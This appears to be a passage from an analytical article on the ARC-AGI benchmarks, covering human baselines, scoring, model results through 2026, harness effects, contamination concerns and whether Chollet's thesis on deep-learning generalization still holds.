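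A broader criticism is that grid puzzles measure one narrow aptitude. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that every task has a single correct answer, and that solving it always means finding the simplest rule that can be built from a known set of concepts. Few problems outside the test have that form. Chollet agrees that ARC is "not an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, and said that failing it means a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. On this view, a low score is much more informative than a high one. But this is still an assumption about what the puzzles measure, and it needs the evidence of validity that Chollet said in 2019 was missing.

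### Harder puzzles and more human testers

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to find by brute force. A library of 100 operations allows a million three-step programs, which a computer can simply try, but a trillion six-step programs. Many of the new tasks therefore combine several rules or need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. In others, the rule changes with the context. For example, the colour of a shape's outline may determine which side of the grid it goes to. Some tasks define symbols whose meanings hold only within the task. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

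This time Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in person. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. A task qualified only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. The designers then divided the tasks into public, semi-private and private evaluation sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the company's servers.

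The official leaderboard's human score of 100% is misleading. It means that at least two people solved each task, and no individual is known to have solved them all. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 66% of all attempts at the test grids, or 75% when averaged by task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the average on the semi-private tasks lower, at 53% or less, since about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each one solved it. A system that scores 60% is therefore probably doing better than the average tester. The post suggests that the human average may be low because a few tasks may have more than one defensible answer, and because people who earn $5 per solution within a time limit do best to skip the hard ones.

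### Buying the grid format

Harder rules don't stop developers from using training data to increase a system's skill. Each ARC task is new, but the format is public, and a computer can check answers automatically. By 2024, researchers had released a collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how a company could go further by having a model invent tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the reasoning that worked, and repeating the process. After millions of tasks, the training data would cover the whole range of such puzzles so densely that a private task would have near neighbours in it.

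In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they believe something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Their evidence is a fragment of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, which has been freely available since 2019, but not that anyone trained it on millions of imitations. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much the exposure raised its score.

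Their answer is to keep building new benchmarks for as long as people can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This follows from the "buying" argument, since any fixed test becomes a known task in time, though critics could call it moving the goalposts. It also means that no single benchmark result could refute Chollet's thesis unless he accepts beforehand that the test is new enough.

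### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal without instructions, by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

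Only 25 of the games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The designers deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and made them work differently. To check that the games differed enough, they asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is a workable version of the program-length comparison in Chollet's formula.

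The score also comes closer to the formula, because it counts how many actions a system needs the first time it meets a game. If a typical successful human finishes a level in $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a system that doesn't finish a game can't get full marks for it. The number of actions is a rough measure of experience, which neither of the earlier benchmarks had. It doesn't include computation, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

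The official leaderboard excludes systems specially prepared for the games, whether through training on lookalikes or through a purpose-built harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what the model can remember between steps. To show why scores on the public games prove nothing, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. The foundation can't inspect companies' training data, so its rule against training on lookalikes relies mainly on the hidden games being different enough from the public ones.

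The foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games, with about ten people trying each game once. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and it describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, compares this to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result, because the selection guarantees a high human score and the formula penalizes anything below it. The human standard for each level was originally the second-best player's performance. In April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median, partly because one lucky early choice could decide who came second.

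The median still includes only people who finished the level. In the play counts from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one public game completed it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the hidden games are harder. So a system could score well below 100% and still play better than the average person tested.

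## How language models fared against the thesis

For about five years, scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles supported his thesis. By his count, base models (which answer directly, without an extended reasoning phase) grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Their score rose only from 0% to about 10%, half the score of the 2020 brute-force search. Chollet took this to confirm that a larger model has more stored programs to retrieve but is no better at assembling a new one.

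In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether this limit mattered, since a model trained on everything people do might never be given a task that was new to it. Chollet answered that nobody can train on everything in advance because the world keeps changing, though he granted that memorized behaviour would be enough in a world that stayed the same. The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly models can be updated. A company that retrains its models every few months could cover most new tasks soon after they appear, even if each model only retrieves what it has stored.

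### Adapting during the test

Scores began to rise when developers turned to test-time adaptation, which is any search, reasoning or further training that a system carries out on the problem it is given. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* describes how the leading ARC competitors of 2024 did this. They made many variants of a puzzle's few demonstration pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trained a language model on them before it answered. This training still used gradient descent, but it now changed the model's weights for every puzzle. Some competitors also generated many candidate answers and picked two by voting. *ARC-AGI-3* gives 53.5% as the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks that year.

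OpenAI's o3 adapted by reasoning at length instead. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that a preview version scored 75.7% in December 2024 with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and 172 times as much computation.

Published costs for these runs differ widely because OpenAI never sold this version, so the foundation had to estimate them from other models' prices. In 2025 it used the rates for o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Those rates gave ARC Prize's figure of $200 a task for the cheaper setting and around $30,000 for the other, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported. Since December 2025 the foundation has used the lower rates for o3-pro, which give $26 and $4,560. People solve such puzzles for about $5 each.

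Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that the model "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", the inability to recombine knowledge for a new problem. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought with another model judging them, but said this was speculation. Such a search would be a version of the guided program search he had long recommended.

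The breakthrough was narrower than the headline scores suggested. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. Chollet had warned that the preview might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. Data Phoenix reported that the estimate at that benchmark's launch was 4% for the cheaper setting.

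ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for models for little more than a year. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, but by July 2026 several commercial models scored about 90%, well above the average for human testers.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | December 2024 | 76–88% | about 4% (estimate) | – |
| GPT-4.5 (base model) | early 2025 | about 10% | 0% | – |
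| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

### Astra and the two harnesses

Chollet was still confident in the thesis at the start of 2026. He and his colleagues wrote in their January report on the 2025 competition that AI reasoning remains tied to what a model already knows, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support this. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. The best score rose to 7.8% in early July with GPT-5.6 and to 30.2% two weeks later with Claude Opus 5.

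OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the two harnesses keep different amounts of information available to the model between moves.

In the standard harness, only the notes in the model's visible reply carry over to the next move. The model loses its hidden reasoning and has to work out again anything it didn't write down. The other harness, Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning from move to move and shortens the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

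The adapter is probably the fairer comparison with people, since the human testers kept their memory between moves. It also gives the model no hints about the games, unlike many purpose-built harnesses. One such harness, developed around three public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a fourth game but left it at 0% on a fifth. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perfect scores on the public games, but the team used another model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Astra's 99.9% score is on the hidden games, which are harder.

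Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes everyone who got stuck. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after models could complete the games, but it found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. Part of Astra's method, as its notes show, was to invent a shorthand for each game's rules and objects. One of its plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

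People are still cheaper than Astra, whose 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. If they complete 42% of attempts, as they did on the public games, a completed game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

By November, two other companies had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Scores are lower in the standard harness, where *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, the best score so far, and the new Astra at 70.3%.

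The yearly competition is a useful check on the companies' results, because ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their methods and run them without internet access. Faisal reports the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24% a year earlier, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files for later use. The system is not trained on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in text. However, it was built for this task, and Frieder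 credits its performance to many separate design and training choices, so part of its skill comes from its developer.

The foundation's post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test the ability to create new ideas. Such a test fits poorly with the criterion Chollet gave when he wrote about o3, that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Creating new ideas isn't easy for most people, so a machine could fail the test and still meet his criterion.

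### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the thesis was wrong. Astra, a deep network trained by gradient descent, learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people needed. That is close to what Chollet meant by extreme generalization, which he had said such networks would never achieve by adding layers and data.

A much smaller network raises doubts about the need for dense sampling. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, using gradient descent and no search. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks without having seen any neighbouring puzzles, though its designers gave it some prior knowledge by building symmetries into the network.

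Chollet says he was right about static models and that test-time adaptation is what changed. The order of events supports him, because it shows that size alone wasn't enough. GPT-4.5, one of the largest base models ever built, came out after the o3 preview but scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, where o3 had scored 76%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the base models of March 2026 still did poorly on that benchmark.

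But the Astra results make it harder to say what counts as static. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", barely below its score at maximum effort. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at the same setting. So on these games, a record of what had happened so far mattered more than long deliberation. Astra's weights stayed fixed throughout, so a fixed network can evidently adapt to a new game if its input includes what it has already tried. Astra's training surely included a great deal of reasoning, so this doesn't vindicate the base models of 2020. But it does mean that the limit Chollet identified applied to one way of training and using deep networks, a much smaller claim than the one he made in 2017.

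Another explanation, less flattering to the models, is that companies now densely sample whole families of tasks rather than the possible inputs to one task. Chollet and colleagues believe this happened with both sets of grid puzzles. Besides Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour names, they report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version used 138,000. Ninety-six tokens leave little room for search, so the model may already have learned something close to the puzzle's rule, though one puzzle isn't enough to establish that.

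### Good at puzzles, bad at games

Many models score high on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but very low on the games. If the puzzle scores reflected a general ability to adapt, they should carry over at least partly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on the puzzles and 2.8% on the games, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0% and 0.4%. Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, a stronger puzzle solver, scored 96.5% and 2.6%. All of these models came out in October or November 2026, after Astra.

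One would expect this if training had covered grid puzzles densely and small games hardly at all. It counts against the idea that reasoning during the test is enough to produce adaptability. But the games are also longer and require exploration, and the scoring formula squares any inefficiency, so a model with a moderate weakness could score near zero. Memory also accounts for part of the gap. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on the games, and OpenAI's two settings tripled its game scores, though a tripled score is still far below 92.5%.

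Astra is harder to explain by dense sampling. OpenAI's best score in the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. Training on thousands of imitation games could have produced that jump, but so could a general improvement in reasoning, and outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI hasn't published its training data. The hidden games work differently from the public ones, so the imitations would have had to cover a much wider range of rules. If they did, and that range includes nearly any small game people can invent, Patel's question from 2024 becomes pressing again, because it is unclear what the model would still lack within that range.

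*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) looked beyond puzzle scores by testing whether a model can do anything else with a rule it has apparently found. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a Python program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one and find an input that would produce a given output.

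The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the normal way, by filling in the output grid, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made by hand, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%. This fits the dense-sampling explanation, since ARC-like training material would cover filling in the grid. A system that had worked out the rule should be able to use it in other ways.

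Some of the drop is expected by chance, because a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore looked at cases where a model had written a correct program for the rule but failed another test. The wrong answer matched the program's output only about 21% of the time on the public tasks, so most of these mistakes didn't come from applying the rule consistently.

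They call this a failure to apply a rule that the model had formalized correctly. However, each test began in a fresh conversation, so the model no longer had its program and had to infer the rule again. Unreliability alone would produce much the same result. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of those tasks were passed in both runs. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and all five are older than Astra.

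The study has no human scores on the five tests, so it's hard to say how much of the drop reflects a weakness specific to machines. Many people who can see at a glance how a coloured shape should move couldn't write a Python program to move it, and they might also misjudge one of five examples.
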